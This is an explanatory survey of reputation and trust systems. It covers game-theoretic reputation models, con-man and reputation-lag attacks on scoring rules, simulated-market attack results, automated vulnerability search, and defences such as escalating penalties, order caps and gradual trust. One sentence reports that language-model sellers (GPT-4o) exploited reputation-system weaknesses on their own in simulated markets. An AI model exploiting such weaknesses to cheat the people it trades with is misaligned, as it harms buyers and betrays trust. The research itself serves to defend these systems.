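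The same reasoning gives a definite answer for our seller. Suppose it will make exactly 1,000 sales, each to a different buyer, and everyone knows this. A buyer values the good at 120 and pays 100 in advance, so buying is worthwhile if the chance of delivery is at least 5/6. Buyers believe there is a 1% chance that the seller is committed, meaning it would ship every order no matter how much it could gain by stealing. We ignore discounting to keep the sums short.

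The last buyer knows that an opportunist will steal, so they buy only if the probability that the seller is committed is at least 5/6. At the second-to-last sale, the opportunist ships just often enough that a delivery raises the last buyer's belief to 5/6. The chance of delivery at that sale is the current belief divided by 5/6. This buyer also needs that chance to be at least 5/6, so the current belief must be at least (5/6)². With n sales left, the required belief is (5/6)ⁿ, which drops below 1% at n = 26.

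In this equilibrium, an opportunist ships all of the first 974 orders. It may steal at any of the last 26, so each delivery in that stretch makes buyers more confident that the seller is committed, because an opportunist might have stolen instead. If the seller reaches the last sale with a clean record, buyers think it 83% likely to be committed. From the 25th-last sale onwards, a buyer who sees a clean record buys with a probability of 75%. This makes the opportunist indifferent between shipping and stealing, because shipping earns 25 now plus a 75% chance of stealing 100 at the next sale, which is worth the same as stealing 100 now.

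A much smaller initial belief makes little difference. At 10%, only the last 13 sales are at risk, and at 0.1%, only the last 38 are. Each tenfold drop adds about 13 more, however long the seller has been trading.

### What an honest record guarantees

Pei (2022), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, credits Fudenberg and Levine (1989) with the main result for games without an end date. If buyers think the seller may be committed to honesty, and they see everything it has done, a patient seller can secure nearly the payoff it would get if they knew it was honest.

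The proof limits how many times buyers can wrongly refuse to pay. Suppose our seller must stock the good before it knows whether the buyer will pay. It can return unsold stock at no loss, and later buyers can see whether it had any. A buyer refuses to pay only if they think the chance that the seller has stock is below 5/6. If the seller does have stock, the next buyer's belief that it is committed is at least 1.2 times as high. If that belief starts at 1%, this can happen at most 25 times before the belief would exceed 100%. An honest seller therefore loses at most 25 sales because buyers distrust it.

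The value of this guarantee depends on the seller's patience. If all 25 refusals come at the start, a seller with δ = 0.999 gets about 24,400 of the 25,000 that full trust would bring, while a seller with δ = 0.9 gets only 18 of 250. The argument fails if a refusal hides the seller's conduct, because a seller whom nobody trusts cannot show that it is trustworthy.

The guarantee also protects only sellers. Pei notes that the same model has equilibria in which the seller rarely does what the committed type would do, and buyers get the lowest payoff they can be held to. Always behaving honestly would earn the seller a good income, but a plan that includes a lot of cheating may earn at least as much.

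### How small thefts use up a reputation

In the calculations so far, one theft exposes an opportunist, but in practice a missing parcel may just have been lost. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived players. The short-lived players see only a noisy signal of what the long-lived player did, such as whether a parcel arrived. The long-lived player is either committed to one way of behaving or free to do whatever benefits it most.

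In their example, the seller earns 2 per period if it is honest and buyers trust it, 3 if it cheats buyers who trust it, and 1 if it cheats buyers who expect it to. Suppose buyers get a good signal 90% of the time when the seller is honest and 10% of the time when it cheats. If everyone knows the seller is an opportunist, it can average at most 1.875, because buyers sometimes punish it for bad signals that occur even when it is honest. If buyers think there is some chance that it is committed to honesty, a sufficiently patient opportunist can expect to average almost 2.

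Cripps and colleagues prove that this advantage is temporary. If honesty isn't the seller's best choice in a single sale, then in every equilibrium buyers will almost surely recognize an opportunist eventually.

If buyers were sure that an opportunist would ship the next order, they would learn nothing about the seller's type from a missing parcel, since both types would ship and lose parcels equally often. In the simplest equilibria, buyers' behaviour depends only on their current belief, so they wouldn't react to the loss, and the opportunist would do better to steal. So the opportunist must sometimes steal, and the thefts slowly show up in its record.

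The general proof relies on beliefs about the seller eventually stabilizing. After that, a single bad signal hardly changes them, so the seller loses almost nothing by stealing a little. An opportunist therefore keeps making small thefts, which together reveal that it is an opportunist.

Suppose accidents destroy 5% of all parcels, and an opportunist also steals 1% of its orders. Its buyers fail to receive 5.95% of their orders, compared with 5% for a committed seller. If a buyer initially thinks the two types are equally likely, one missing parcel lowers the probability that the seller is committed from 50% to only 45.7%. But after 10,000 sales by an opportunist, that probability will typically have fallen to about 1 in 8,000.

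This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result because the two results answer different questions. Fudenberg and Levine fix the buyers' initial doubt and study what a sufficiently patient seller can expect at the start, while Cripps and colleagues fix the seller's patience and study what happens eventually, which may take a very long time. Mailath and Samuelson (2015) present both results in *Reputations in Repeated Games* and conclude that under imperfect monitoring the guaranteed payoff becomes irrelevant in the long run. In *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) extend their result to reputations that aren't public.

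A reputation can last if buyers see every action perfectly, because then the smallest theft exposes the seller. It can also last if buyers have a reason to keep doubting. If a shop may change hands without notice, buyers can't be sure who runs it today, even after ten thousand sales, so the owner must keep proving itself. Cripps and colleagues think any model of long-run reputation needs some such source of fresh uncertainty.

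### Rebuilding trust in order to steal again

Forgetting also creates new uncertainty, but it lets an opportunist build a reputation and defect repeatedly. Suppose buyers see only the seller's last K sales. If all K are clean, buyers place an ordinary order and pay in advance. Otherwise, they place a small trial order, which earns the seller nothing but counts as a clean sale if the seller ships it.

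The seller can now steal 100, ship K trial orders, and repeat. At δ = 0.9, this cycle is worth 100/(1 − 0.9^(K+1)), while permanent honesty is worth 250. The cycle is worth 291 with K = 3, so the seller keeps stealing, but only 244 with K = 4, so the seller stays honest.

Buyers can have good reason to trust a clean record, even though opportunists have one just before they steal. Committed sellers always have clean records, while at K = 3 an opportunist has one only a quarter of the time. If at least 56% of sellers are committed, a seller with a clean record is committed with probability at least 5/6, which makes buying worthwhile.

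Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) analysed this situation with buyers who see the seller's last K actions in order and decide for themselves how much to trust it. After a theft, trust returns gradually, even while buyers can still see the theft and know from it that the seller is an opportunist. They also know that the seller is now rebuilding its record, so they can safely trade with it. Their trades help inflate what Liu and Skrzypacz call a reputation bubble, which harms later buyers who can no longer see the theft.

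Cycles can also arise when the full record exists but is costly to check. In *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (Liu, 2006), customers pay to look into a firm's past. If they all looked far back, cheating would be unprofitable and checking would be a waste of money, but if none did, the firm would always cheat. Customers therefore choose at random how far back to look, and the firm repeatedly builds up its reputation and exploits it. The published version (Liu, 2011) adds that an opportunistic firm behaves well until even the most thorough customers can't see its past cheating, and then exploits those who trust it most.

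These cycles depend on how the temptation to cheat changes with trust. Pei points out that in both Liu's model and Liu and Skrzypacz's, cheating is more tempting when buyers trust the seller more. This is plausible when trust brings larger orders or more payment in advance, as it does for our seller.

Pei assumes the opposite, that good work costs the seller less when the customer trusts it. The cycle then breaks down, because a seller will restore its reputation only if customers trust it more afterwards. If good work is worthwhile when customers trust the seller little, it is even more worthwhile when they trust the seller a lot, so the seller has no reason to exploit its restored reputation. Over an infinite future, it shirks at most once when its visible record is clean. Customers can therefore trust a clean record, even one that covers a single sale, and a patient seller can always secure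 an honest seller's payoff.

### Why a longer memory can protect buyers less

Pei shows that a longer record can protect buyers less when they see only totals, even though more buyers can see each theft. eBay and eLance, for example, disclosed how many positive and negative ratings a seller had received in the last six months, but not when the seller received each one.

Suppose buyers see how many of the last K orders the seller failed to ship, and they expect it to steal exactly one order in every K. Each buyer sees one theft and knows that the seller isn't committed. But the buyer can't tell how long ago the theft happened, so the chance that the seller steals the next order is 1/K. In the running example, a buyer accepts a risk of up to 1/6. With K = 10, the risk is 10%, so everybody keeps buying, and the seller keeps stealing every tenth order. With K = 5, the risk is 20%, and a buyer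 who sees one theft refuses to pay.

A longer window thus lets more buyers punish a theft but gives each of them less reason to do so. Under the assumption about costs above, Pei proves that a patient seller works hard in almost every period in all equilibria only if K is below some cutoff. If buyers could see the order of events, they would know when the next theft was due and could refuse to buy then, but they would face the other problems of visible sequences.

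Pei compares this simple rule with more elaborate rating systems by Ekmekci (2011) and Vong (2022), which are designed for sellers whose cost of good work doesn't depend on trust. Each system has an equilibrium in which a patient seller works hard in almost all periods, but may also have worse equilibria.

The effect of reputation also depends on how old records are forgotten. *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, a dissertation, examines a game by Ely and Välimäki in which a long memory makes even a good mechanic misbehave. Dishonest mechanics always recommend a costly engine replacement, so the good one avoids recommending it even when a car needs it, and motorists stop coming. The problem remains if motorists see only a large, fixed number of recent repairs. If old repairs fade from memory fast enough, the good mechanic stops worrying about appearances and makes the right repair,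 because that is his best choice in the present transaction. For a seller who is paid in advance, the best choice in the present transaction is to keep the money without delivering, so the same fading encourages theft.

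## How do agents exploit particular scoring rules, and how much do they gain?

A seller that knows how buyers calculate its score can work out how many honest sales make up for each theft. Salehi-Abari and White describe a simple way to use this in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*. In their con-man attack, the seller delivers a fixed number of times, defects once, and repeats. In a later paper, they made the attack more efficient by tying it to the score. The seller delivers until its score reaches a threshold T it chooses, defects, then delivers until the score is back at T.

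### How many honest sales repair a theft

Suppose buyers use the Beta rule and the seller chooses a threshold of 0.8. A new seller reaches 4/5 after three deliveries. One defection lowers the score to 4/6, or 0.67, and four deliveries bring it back to 8/10. The next defection lowers it only to 8/11, or 0.73, and four more deliveries bring it back to 12/15. The drops get smaller as the record grows, but each one takes four deliveries to repair.

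A seller keeps its score at T if a share T of its new sales succeed, so it must make T/(1 − T) deliveries for each defection. That is 4 deliveries at a threshold of 0.8, 9 at 0.9 and 19 at 0.95. In the running example, a seller at 0.8 earns 4 × 25 + 100 = 200 over five sales, compared with 125 if it is honest. Each defection earns it an extra 75, which averages 15 per sale at a threshold of 0.8 but only 3.75 at 0.95.

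The score is accurate here, but buyers shouldn't accept it, because in the running example they need a 5/6 chance of delivery to break even. If buyers set their minimum score at exactly 5/6, the seller can steal every sixth order and earn 225 instead of 150, and buyers as a group gain nothing from trading with it.

Refusing to deal with anyone who scores below 0.8 doesn't stop the attack either, because the seller can build up a margin before each defection. After seven deliveries its score is 8/9, and a defection lowers it to exactly 8/10. Four more deliveries raise it to 12/14, and the next defection lowers it to 12/15, which is 0.8 again. By repeating this cycle, the seller still steals every fifth order without its score falling below 0.8 again.

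Salehi-Abari and White derived similar counts for the other rules. The table uses a threshold of 0.8 on the scale from −1 to 1 (0.9 on the Beta scale) and rounds the counts up to whole deliveries. The profits are for the running example.

| Rule | Deliveries per defection | Profit per cycle | Honest profit on the same sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 9 | 325 | 250 |
| Yu–Singh, α = 0.1, β = −0.2 | 3 | 175 | 100 |
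| Yu–Singh, α = 0.025, β = −0.35 | 18 | 550 | 475 |
| Regret | at most 9 | 325 | 250 |
| FIRE, c = 8 | 6 | 250 | 175 |

Under Yu and Singh's rule, the number of deliveries needed to repair one defection is ln(1 + β)/ln(1 − α), whatever the threshold. With α = 0.1 and β = −0.2, this is 2.1. The designer can raise this number by choosing a smaller α or a larger penalty, but the seller can respond by defecting less often. In their earlier simulations, Salehi-Abari and White made a defection count ten times as much as a delivery (α = 0.05 and β = −0.5). Over 400 interactions, sellers that delivered 20, 30 or 40 times between defections still ended up trusted.

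For Regret, the count is always below (1 + T)/(1 − T). This is the Beta formula converted to the other scale, so weighting recent ratings more heavily doesn't make the attack require more deliveries in the long run. Over many cycles, good and bad ratings appear among the recent ones in the same proportions as in the whole record. In the simulations, a seller that delivered five times per defection settled at a score of 0.66, and one that delivered 40 times per defection settled at 0.95.

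FIRE reacts more sharply than Regret to a defection, but the seller needs fewer deliveries to restore trust because FIRE also discounts past behavior faster. At c = 4, the setting with the sharpest reaction among those Salehi-Abari and White tried, the seller needs 4.4 deliveries to return to 0.8. At c = 32, it needs 7.8.

FIRE's sharp drops would still help a buyer who refuses any seller scoring below 0.8. With c = 8, one defection lowers a seller's score from 1 to about 0.76, even after a long perfect record, so this buyer would stop trading with a thief after the first theft. The buyer would also refuse an honest seller after one lost parcel. Since all ratings lose weight at the same rate, that seller's score wouldn't recover until somebody bought from it again.

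Some of these attacks require the seller to know the rule's parameters. Against the Beta rule and Regret, the seller can calculate how many deliveries it needs from its own threshold. Against Yu and Singh's rule it must know α and β, and against FIRE it must know c. Salehi-Abari and White therefore rate the Beta rule and Regret as more vulnerable. The difference matters less if the seller can see its own score, because it can deliver until the score recovers. A seller that can't see its score can deliver a few more times than it thinks necessary.

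The theorems show that the number of deliveries needed to repair a score doesn't keep rising from one theft to the next, but they don't show that the attack is profitable. They cover one buyer that relies on first-hand experience. In the simulations, that buyer played tit-for-tat, so the score didn't affect its behavior. A buyer that always picked the highest-rated seller might have switched to a rival with a better record. Salehi-Abari and White also propose their own rule, AER, under which each repair takes more deliveries than the last.

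### Attacks in a simulated market

The seller in these examples earns the same from every theft, but it can earn more by stealing only expensive orders. Suppose it must make nine deliveries for each theft, and it delivers nine orders worth 5 each and steals one worth 100. With the same 25% margin on every order, it earns 111.25, about three times the 36.25 it would earn honestly. If all ten orders were worth 100, it would earn only 1.3 times as much as an honest seller.

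Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested this and other attacks in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. 250 sellers were honest, 250 cheated at random half the time, and 250 followed the attack under test. The market offered 1,000 products, most of them cheap, and all sellers charged the same price for a given product. The margin was 25% of the price, as in the running example. Each buyer needed up to five products a day and generally chose the seller with the highest score.

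Buyers paid in advance and found out 14 days later whether a seller had cheated them. They then reported the result truthfully, and in the systems that use reports, every buyer received every report. Every 100 days, newcomers replaced about 5% of the buyers and honest sellers. Strategic sellers stayed and could open new accounts for free. Each simulation lasted 1,000 days, and the results cover the last 500.

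Kerr and Cohen tested five systems. Earlier sections described Beta, TRAVOS and Basic Trunits, which requires sellers to lock up trust units to make a sale. In the fourth, by Tran and Cohen, each buyer learns only from its own purchases. The fifth, a later model by Yu and Singh, differs from the updating rule above and treats a lack of evidence separately from evidence of dishonesty.

The attacks worked as follows:

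- **Reputation lag.** The seller is honest for 45 days, cheats for 15 days before the bad reports can take effect, and then opens new accounts.
- **Value imbalance.** The seller delivers small orders and steals large ones, while keeping the ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a minimum.
- **Re-entry.** The seller cheats on every sale, abandons the account and opens another.
- **Duplicate accounts.** The seller never cheats, but offers the same products through many accounts.
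- **Combined.** The seller runs all the attacks except duplicate accounts at once, each through a separate account.

The table shows the average profit of a strategic seller as a percentage of an honest seller's. The first row gives the profit of sellers that cheat at random, for comparison.

| Attack | Tran–Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu–Singh (later model) | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
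| Random cheating | 122% | 63% | 58% | 82% | 0% |
| Reputation lag | 139% | 59% | 74% | 270% | 101% |
| Value imbalance | 146% | 126% | 225% | 200% | 35% |
| Re-entry | 5,573% | 229% | 310% | 263% | 292% |
| Duplicate accounts | 332% | 307% | 318% | 492% | 521% |
| Combined | 6,765% | 288% | 613% | 723% | 578% |

Four of the five systems made random cheating less profitable than honesty, but every system failed against at least three of the deliberate attacks. An honest seller keeps a quarter of the price as profit and a thief keeps all of it, so a thief earns more if it sells more than a quarter as much. Under Beta, re-entry sellers sold 57% as much as honest ones and still earned more than twice the profit.

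### Why the systems failed in different places

The reputation lag attack succeeded against Beta the first time, but Beta resisted it when the attackers came back under new names. By then, buyers had pooled their reports and knew which sellers were reliable, so they preferred those sellers to unknown ones.

Re-entry sellers also came back as unknowns, but they did much better against Beta. Kerr and Cohen attribute this to the range of products the attackers offered, since a seller that never intends to deliver can advertise every product, including those it can't make. Suppose a product is offered by one honest seller and one cheat with nine accounts, all unknown to the buyer. The buyer has only a 10% chance of choosing the honest seller and learning that it is reliable. If it picks one of the cheat's accounts instead, it learns to avoid an account that the cheat was going to abandon anyway.

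Sellers could exploit Beta through value imbalance, which means delivering small orders and cheating on large ones. This worked because Kerr and Cohen's version counted every sale equally, so delivering an order for 5 offset cheating on an order for 100. Basic Trunits limited these sellers to 35% of honest profit because a seller loses more trust units by cheating on a large order than it earns by delivering a small one. But the market gives new sellers some units to start with, so sellers could exploit Basic Trunits by cheating and then rejoining under a new identity.

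TRAVOS did worse than Beta against both attacks, although it protects better against lies. Every witness in this market told the truth, so discounting unproven witnesses only delayed useful warnings. Kerr and Cohen suggest a further reason for the 225%. Once a TRAVOS buyer has enough first-hand experience of a seller, it stops consulting others. If the seller then starts stealing, each regular customer has to discover the theft separately.

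The sales figures support this explanation. Value imbalance sellers sold 155% as much as honest sellers under TRAVOS and 80% as much under Beta. With a 25% margin, the reported profits imply that thefts made up about 15% of their revenue under TRAVOS and 19% under Beta. They earned more under TRAVOS because they sold nearly twice as much, even though thefts made up a smaller share of their revenue.

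A seller can use the combined attack without knowing which system a market uses, because accounts whose attacks fail attract few buyers and cost nothing to keep, while accounts whose attacks succeed make money. Kerr and Cohen conclude that keeping the scoring rule secret gives little protection. Attackers may not need a list of known tricks either. In the simulated markets of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), sellers controlled by the language model GPT-4o exploited weaknesses in reputation systems on their own.

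### How far these figures can be trusted

Kerr and Cohen report one example run for each attack and system, without error margins. They say results were very consistent from run to run, so the large differences are probably real, but the gap between 101% and 100% may not be. They also chose the attackers' settings arbitrarily, such as the 45 honest and 15 dishonest days. A seller that tuned these settings could earn more, so Beta's 59% doesn't show that Beta resists every version of the reputation lag attack.

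Free accounts matter more, because re-entry and duplicate accounts depend on them completely and the combined attack uses several accounts at once. If an account cost more than a thief could take before buyers caught on, re-entry would be unprofitable. Value imbalance is the strongest evidence against the scoring rules themselves, because a seller needs only one account to carry it out. It beat honesty in four of the five systems.

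The percentages also depend on the mix of sellers, and this market had an unusually large number of cheats. In each test, 500 of the 750 sellers cheated in some way. With fewer cheats, buyers would find honest sellers sooner, but each cheat would have fewer rivals. Kerr and Cohen defend the mix by arguing that cheating will spread if it is profitable, and that a system should withstand the behaviour it exists to prevent. They left other mixes for later work, so the table can't show how profitable cheating would be for the first cheat in an honest market.

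Other assumptions in the simulation also favoured the systems. Buyers always left honest ratings, but real buyers sometimes lie or don't leave a rating. Sellers could fill any number of orders, so buyers who had found a reliable seller never had to go elsewhere. If the best sellers ran out of stock, some of their customers would have to try unknown sellers, and a cheat returning under a new name would get more business.

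### Stealing faster than the news travels

Sirur and Muller, in *The Reputation Lag Attack*, think that Kerr and Cohen defined this attack too narrowly. Sirur and Muller count any case where someone accepts a deal that they would have refused if they had known everything other users knew. The attacker doesn't have to be honest first. Under this definition, Kerr and Cohen's re-entry attack is also a lag attack, since the sellers rely on the 14 days before buyers discover the thefts. Beta is then much more vulnerable to delay than one would infer from the 59%.

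In Kerr and Cohen's market, buyers waited 14 days to learn what had happened, and then everyone heard at the same time. Sirur and Muller study the opposite case, in which a victim knows immediately but the news spreads from person to person. Each user counts the good and bad deals they have heard about, and refuses to trade if the balance is too poor.

They prove that if users ignore when each deal took place, no strategy beats completing all the honest deals, waiting, and then cheating until nobody will deal with the attacker. The proof takes two consecutive actions in which the attacker cheats and then deals honestly, and reverses their order. This gives the good news more time to spread and the bad news less, so every user thinks at least as well of the attacker as before, and repeating such swaps never hurts the attacker. The argument fails if users give recent conduct more weight, because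 the early honest deals then lose value during the wait.

In *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, Sirur and Muller (2022) measured the effect in simulations with 400 users. Users averaged about 20 contacts and exchanged all news about the attacker with each contact about once per time unit. They refused to trade with the attacker once they knew of at least five more thefts than honest deals. An attacker who made no honest deals could therefore steal five times in total if news spread instantly, or five times from each user (2,000 times in total) if it never spread.

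An attacker's result between these limits depends mostly on its speed. The 400 users together had about 4,000 conversations per time unit. Attackers that acted much more slowly than this did little better than they would have with no delay. Those that made about 4,000 attempts per time unit got roughly halfway to the maximum, and much faster ones came close to it. If a time unit is a week, an attacker at the halfway point makes about ten attempts a week on each user.

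An attacker gains far more from honest deals by completing them before it steals than by mixing them with thefts. In the simulations, 64 honest deals scattered at random allowed about 64 extra thefts. If the attacker instead completes the deals first and waits until everyone has heard about them, each of the 400 users gives it credit for all 64. Each deal then allows up to 400 extra thefts, one per user. In total, the attacker can steal up to 69 times from each user, or 27,600 times, provided it acts before the victims can warn each other.

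Attackers don't need to wait long. News of a single deal took 0.835 time units on average to reach everybody, or about six days if a unit is a week. Very fast attackers that waited at least one time unit came close to the maximum of 27,600. Slower attackers gained less from waiting because news of their thefts reached other agents before they did. Waiting at random moments between deals and thefts made the results worse for attackers, since it gave news of the thefts time to spread too.

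Choosing victims carefully helped attackers much less than speed did. Slow attackers did slightly better by targeting users with few contacts, who spread warnings more slowly. This advantage disappeared in networks where users had similar positions. Fast attackers did worse this way because they kept returning to people who already refused to deal with them. Knowing in advance who would refuse helped medium-speed attackers modestly.

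Finding the best possible attack can be extremely hard. Sirur and Muller consider an attacker who knows exactly when every pair of users will talk. They prove that deciding whether this attacker can complete a given number of thefts without any honest deals is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case would also solve many famous problems that have no known fast method. This gives buyers little protection, because the result concerns the hardest cases and a fast attacker that picks victims at random already gets close to the maximum.

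The reputation lag attack works best as an exit strategy because the attacker profits most by committing all its thefts at the end. By the time it has finished, everyone has heard about the thefts and nobody will trade with it again. A seller that was about to leave the market loses nothing by this, and one that can return under a new name loses little.

Sirur and Muller found no well-documented attacks of this kind outside simulations, though they suspect some may be on record under other names. The results apply most directly to networks in which users warn each other. On a site like eBay, everyone can see a published rating, so most of the delay comes before the rating, while the buyer waits for a parcel. Sirur and Muller concede that an attacker may be unable to act 100,000 times as fast as its victims communicate if messages take seconds, but they consider it possible if news takes days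 or weeks.

### Searching for weaknesses automatically

Kerr and Cohen point out that a failed attack doesn't prove a system safe, because a better version of the attack might succeed. Some researchers therefore use programs to find attacks instead of inventing them by hand. Güneş, Tran-Thanh and Norman, in *Identifying Vulnerabilities in Trust and Reputation Systems*, built one that searches for the false reports that most improve a chosen seller's rank.

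One attack that the program found shows that a seller may need only a few false reports to reach first place. Five sellers have Beta-style scores, and the attacker is third with 0.62, behind rivals at 0.63 and 0.72. It can add five false reports through witnesses it controls, and it uses one to praise itself, one to criticise the second-placed seller and three to criticise the leader. It then ranks first with 0.63, while the former leader has 0.62. Because the attacker's own score barely changes, a system that watched only for sudden rises would miss the attack.

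The main experiments had 20 sellers and 20 witnesses, of whom the attacker controlled two. The program tried only 1% of the possible attacks, choosing them either at random or with a method that concentrates on promising areas. Random search did at least as well as the other method against every system, probably because similar attacks often have very different effects. On average, the program raised the attacker by at least two places in every system tested. TRAVOS and EigenTrust were the most vulnerable, and several systems did worse than a plain average of the reports. The most effective attacks usually combined false reports about the attacker with false reports about its rivals.

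These attacks use lies rather than defections, but an attacker can combine the two, since a higher rank brings more orders to steal. Güneş and colleagues assume that the attacker sees all the evidence and knows which system is in use, so their search tests the worst case. A real attacker would probably gain less.

A search can find weaknesses but can't show that none remain. In *Modeling and quantitative verification of trust systems against malicious attackers*, Bidgoly and Torkladani (2016) instead propose formal verification, which checks a mathematical model of the system against a precisely stated requirement. In *Model checking of robustness properties in trust and reputation systems*, Ghasempouri and Torkladani (2020) argue that earlier verification methods covered too few scoring rules and kinds of requirement. Güneş and colleagues doubt that Bidgoly and Torkladani's approach is practical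 for large systems, because even a single attacker has so many possible sequences of actions.

In *On Robustness of Trust Systems* (2014), Muller et al. argue that designers shouldn't test only against attacks they have thought of. They define an attacker that can use every possible strategy, and prove that a system robust against one such attacker is also robust against several.

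## Which defences work, and what do they cost honest agents?

A buyer can make defection less profitable by making trust harder to win back, limiting how much a trusted seller can take, making new identities harder to obtain, or holding some of the seller's money. None of these defences stops every attack, and each burdens honest sellers in some way.

| Defence | Weakness it addresses | What honest sellers pay |
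|---|---|---|
| Penalties that grow with each defection | Repeated thefts under one name | Accidents count as defections |
| Limits on order size | One very large theft | They must turn away large orders |
| Orders that start small | Impatient sellers with no record | Low profits at first |
| Waiting periods and entry fees | Returning under a new name | Newcomers pay as much as returning cheats |
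| Bonds | Theft just before leaving the market | Locked-up money, and forfeits after accidents |

### Making trust harder to win back

Salehi-Abari and White give the example of two bakers, Carol and Alice, who buy flour from the same dishonest miller. Each starts with 50 kg a day and doubles her order after ten good shipments. The miller then sends bad flour. Carol goes back to 50 kg and doubles her order again after another ten good shipments, so he can repeat the trick forever. Alice cuts her order to 40 kg and waits for twenty good shipments before she doubles it. She cuts it further each time he cheats, and cancels after five rounds.

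Their scoring rule, AER, works like Alice. It uses Yu and Singh's formulas, in which α sets how much a delivery raises the score and β how much a defection lowers it. Under AER, each defection also changes both numbers for the future:

α becomes α × (1 − |β|)

|β| becomes |β| + γ(1 − |β|).

The constant γ is between 0 and 1. In one of Salehi-Abari and White's settings, α starts at 0.1, β at −0.2, and γ is 0.1. The first defection changes α to 0.08 and β to −0.28. Repairing a defection still takes ln(1 + β)/ln(1 − α) deliveries, but each defection now lowers both α and β. The first defection takes 4 deliveries to repair, the second 8, and the next six take 15, 30, 66, 159, 419 and 1,214. Under Yu and Singh's original rule, 3 deliveries are always enough.

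Salehi-Abari and White prove that under AER this number rises with every defection and has no upper limit, so a seller can't keep stealing at a constant rate and return to the same score each time. If our seller steals whenever its score reaches 0.8, it can steal 8 times in its first 1,000 orders, compared with nearly 250 times under the original rule.

An earlier version of the defence also worked in simulations. Sellers that delivered 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 times between defections all had low scores after 400 interactions, although those that defected less often took longer to lose trust.

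The theorem only covers scores, so a seller may still profit from stealing. Salehi-Abari and White's *DART* counts a trust model as vulnerable only if an attacker is trusted and also earns more than trustworthy agents. If buyers keep ordering while the score recovers, our seller makes 600 more by stealing eight times than the 25,000 it would make honestly. AER reduces this gain but doesn't eliminate it, whereas the original rule would allow a gain of about 18,000.

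### What AER does to an honest seller with bad luck

AER treats a lost parcel as a defection. Suppose an honest seller loses every twentieth parcel. With the settings above, its score is 0.98 after 79 orders, including three accidents. Every accident permanently reduces how much each later delivery raises the score. The score is 0.47 after the eighth accident, on order 160, and −0.40 after the ninth, on order 180. The seller would then need about 7,000 deliveries in a row to get back to 0.8. Under Yu and Singh's original rule, its score would never fall below 0.8 after the first accident.

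In the earlier version of AER, α recovers when the seller behaves well, but β never does, and α recovers more slowly as β gets worse. A lower accident rate only delays the collapse, because failures keep accumulating.

*Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (Valapu, Saha and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for scoring companies that make and distribute computer chips. A seller's score rises by the price of each part that passes inspection. Each defective part lowers the score by a percentage that doesn't grow with repeated failures, so a high score loses more points per defect than a low one.

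Valapu and colleagues tested this against sellers that build a reputation and then abuse it. These sellers had a defect rate of 0.1% for 500,000 transactions, then 0.15% or 0.2% for the next 500,000. They ended with roughly the same scores as sellers that had the higher rate from the start. The researchers conclude that the strategy gives no long-term advantage.

But scores can adjust slowly. With a cut of 1% per defect and a defect rate of 0.2%, a seller takes about 35,000 transactions to lose half of its head start. During that time it can sell bad parts on its old record, and the experiment didn't measure how much it would earn. A larger cut would speed up the correction but would also lower honest makers' scores more. With the penalty set to 0.01, which appears to mean a 1% cut, a maker with one defect in 10,000 parts lost about 40% of its potential score over a million transactions.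 Valapu and colleagues therefore recommend a penalty small enough that a normal defect rate barely lowers a maker's score.

### Limiting how much a trusted seller can take

Valapu and colleagues weight score gains by the value of each sale, so a seller can't easily build a high score through small sales. However, cheating cuts the score by the same percentage whether the part is cheap or expensive. A seller with 200 points from forty sales worth 5 each would lose only 2 points by stealing an order for 5,000. To prevent this, buyers must also limit the size of their orders.

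At δ = 0.9, our seller steals only orders above 300, so buyers can keep it honest by capping orders at 300, as long as it expects to go on trading. The cap must apply to the combined value of all open orders. It also means that an honest seller has to turn down an order for 1,000 that it could have handled.

A seller that is about to leave has no future profits to lose, so it will steal the largest order it can get. A limit on order size caps the loss, but any limit above zero leaves something to steal. Tying the limit to the seller's record doesn't solve this either, because the honest sales that build the record are profitable. Under Kerr's trust units, a seller needs 25,000 in honest sales before it can steal an order for 5,000, and at a 25% margin those sales earn it 6,250.

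Still, tying the order limit to a seller's record can protect buyers as a group. Buyers value each good at 20% more than they pay, so honest sales of 25,000 give them a gain of 5,000, the same amount the thief takes from one buyer at the end. If no order may exceed 20% of a seller's past honest sales, a final theft can at most cancel what buyers as a group have gained from that seller, although the buyer who is robbed still bears the whole loss.

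### Starting small

Buyers can also begin with small orders and increase them gradually. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) describes how firms use trial orders and pilot projects to find out whether a supplier in a developing country can carry out a large project. A grant summary on Grantome, a research grant database, gives the example of arms treaties, in which countries usually reduce their weapons in phases because a large, sudden reduction would be disastrous for a country that kept its word while the other cheated.

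The method also exposes cheats, because a party that wouldn't benefit from long-term cooperation may cheat early, while the stakes are low. Whether it does depends on how fast the stakes grow. Suppose orders start at 5 and grow by a fraction g each period until they reach 100. A seller that steals an order worth x gets x. If it delivers instead and steals the next order, it gets 0.25x now and (1 + g)x next period. It therefore steals at once if

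δ(1 + g) < 0.75.

The table shows three growth rates. The last column gives what an honest seller with δ = 0.9 loses compared with receiving full-sized orders from the start, which would be worth 250.

| Growth per period | Periods until orders reach 100 | Sellers that steal the first order | Cost to an honest seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | δ below 0.50 | 107 |
| 20% | 17 | δ below 0.625 | 166 |
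| 7% | 45 | δ below 0.70 | 220 |

Increasing order sizes slowly exposes more cheats while they can take only 5, but honest sellers lose most of the value of their business. If order sizes grow quickly, a moderately impatient seller waits for larger orders before cheating, like the enemy in Sobel's model.

Growth can also keep an impatient seller honest while it lasts. At δ = 0.7, growth of 10% a period is enough, because it raises δ(1 + g) to 0.77. If buyers know when growth will stop, they should expect a theft around then.

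In Watson's models of long-term partnerships, the partners choose the stakes together, and neither knows at first whether the other will cooperate. *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that in the best equilibria the stakes usually start small and grow, and good and bad partners reveal themselves quickly. Two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first. *Starting small to communicate* (2020) finds a similar pattern when one party advises the other. In the equilibria it studies, the stakes must rise over time if the two parties' interests may differ a lot.

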